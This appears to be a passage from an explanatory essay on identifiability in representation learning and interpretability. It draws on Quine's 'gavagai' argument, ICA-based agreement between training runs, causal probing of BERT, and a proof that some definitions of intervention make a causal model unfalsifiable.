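Jørgensen and colleagues point out that identifiability theorems in causal representation learning have the same limit. Even if every observed environment changes only one latent variable, later actions may change several at once. Predicting the effects of such actions requires an assumption about all possible actions, including those outside the data.

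### Quine's rabbit

Most of these results also assume that there is a true variable, concept or reward to recover. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no fact about what words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his argument and the main replies.

A linguist is studying a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit all the speaker's answers equally well.

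The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would not settle whether the word refers to the whole rabbit or to a rabbit part, because the linguist also has to translate "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a "yes" is equally compatible with "rabbit part". The change in one translation compensates for the change in the other, just as a perverse planner compensates for a reversed reward.

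Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve these follow-up questions. Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway replied that a translator could always adjust other parts of the translation to fit the answers, though the result might be very unnatural.

Quine also argued more generally that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations, so a translator who has matched all of a speaker's sentences about observable events could still attribute either of two such theories to the speaker. Noam Chomsky objected that all sciences face this problem, and that nobody concludes from it that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that choosing a theory of the physical world settles what the facts about trees are, but still leaves the translation open. He concluded that translators choose between translations for practical reasons, such as ease of conversation.

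This conclusion depends on Quine's view that only physical facts, specifically facts about observable behaviour, could settle what words mean. Some critics reject the conclusion because it seems to imply that people don't know what they themselves mean.

Researchers who study a neural network have more evidence than Quine's linguist because they can read every weight and change any activation. In the small XOR network, changing an activation ruled out an interpretation that had fitted every output. But complete access doesn't guarantee a single interpretation. Two researchers can agree on every weight and still disagree about which concepts best describe the network, and measuring the weights again won't resolve the disagreement.

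### True variables or agreement

One approach is to assume that the true variables exist. This defines precisely what a method should recover, and researchers can test their methods on simulated data, where they chose the variables themselves. With real text or photographs, they cannot directly check whether they found the right variables, or whether there were any to find.

Even if true variables exist, it may be arbitrary which ones we call true. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a case where every possible action changes the mechanism of just one latent variable. They show that if we reorder the variables and transform each one by a smooth invertible function, the new variables also have a causal model that correctly predicts every action's effects, so neither set is more causal than the other.

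Joshi and colleagues suggest a weaker reading, in which the assumed latent variables only specify the kind of description the researcher wants. For example, we can define linear ICA as a search for the most independent projections of the data, without mentioning hidden causes. The mathematics still holds, but recovering a variable no longer means discovering something that produced the data.

Another answer is to ask only that different methods or training runs agree, which anyone can test by training again. Nelson and colleagues show that if two runs match up to a linear map with a small error ε, applying ICA to their representations makes them match up to the order and sign of their components. The new error is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ don't depend on ε. For this to hold, the representations must have a distribution that ICA can separate. In a large model of cell-microscopy images,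 applying ICA separated biological variation from differences between experimental batches and made the model generalise better.

Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee correctness, because every run may make the same mistake, as when they all fit the same straight line to curved data. Agreement also couldn't show which components of the cell images were biological. There is no neutral definition of agreement either. Some common measures ignore differences that any invertible linear map could remove, while Kornblith and colleagues argue for ignoring only rotations, reflections and overall scale, because the relative sizes of activations can matter.

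### Meaning relative to interventions

Joshi and colleagues prefer a third answer, which ties meaning to what people can do with a system. Two representations are equivalent if they respond the same way to every available observation and intervention, just as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points. Researchers then don't need to ask which description is true.

The causal ladder shows what each kind of evidence can support. For example, Joshi and colleagues report that a linear probe can read a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with over 97% accuracy. This is only an association. To find out whether BERT uses that information, researchers have to intervene, such as by removing it and checking whether BERT gets worse at predicting words.

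On the highest rung, we ask whether BERT would have predicted a different word in one sentence if the information had been absent. Researchers can run the same sentence again, which no doctor can do with a patient. But it is hard to decide what to hold fixed, because changing one activation also changes how later layers process the rest.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as saying more than the method supports. The count depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", so it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

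Under this definition, meaning is not fixed, because a new tool may distinguish two representations that were equivalent before. The definition also guarantees nothing about interventions that nobody can yet carry out. Joshi and colleagues therefore disagree with the purely pragmatic reply that success on a test task is enough. Success on one task justifies a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere.

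### Deciding what counts as an intervention

This approach also needs a rule for matching real actions to interventions in a model. Jørgensen and colleagues show how the rule can become circular. Two quantities, A and B, are correlated. Sofia believes A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A. He tries other actions until one leaves A unchanged, and she says this confirms her model.

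Sofia's prediction can't fail, because she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A stays the same. She could defend her model this way even if B caused A.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements lead to this circularity:

- **Matching results:** if an action produces exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
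- **No conflict:** an action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **No dependence on the list:** whether an action counts as one intervention doesn't depend on which others we are considering.
- **No new dependencies:** an action doesn't count as an intervention if its results violate the independences implied by the causal graph.

Suppose an action changes the data and counts as some intervention d. Its results respect the graph's independences, so some intervention b in the model predicts them exactly, if necessary by replacing every mechanism. By the matching requirement, the action also counts as b. It still counts as d when we also consider b, and the two can't conflict, so d must have predicted the results correctly too. Every action that counts as an intervention therefore confirms the model, so no experiment can refute it.

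Giving up one of these requirements makes the model testable. For example, we could count only interventions that cut a variable off from all its causes. But some actions may then refute a model that was useful for other purposes.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that carries out an intervention, but this requires a measure of simplicity from outside the model. Suppose three positions on the left have rewards of 1, −1 and 1, and a model predicts that going left gives a reward of 1 two-thirds of the time. The prediction is correct if the simplest way of going left is to choose one of these positions at random. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, and the middle position is the closest, the reward is always −1 and the prediction is wrong.

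Interpretability researchers face this problem when they intervene on concepts. Adding a vector to a layer's activations is precisely defined, but that definition doesn't settle whether it counts as "increasing honesty". Jørgensen and colleagues point out that developers might also try to make a language model more honest through different kinds of training, and that there is no shared convention for deciding whether these count as the same intervention.

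An alignment map determines which change to a network's activations counts as a change to a variable in the algorithm. When researchers could fit any invertible map, the algorithm passed the test even on random networks. An experiment can therefore provide evidence that a network does not implement an algorithm only if researchers limit the permitted maps beforehand.
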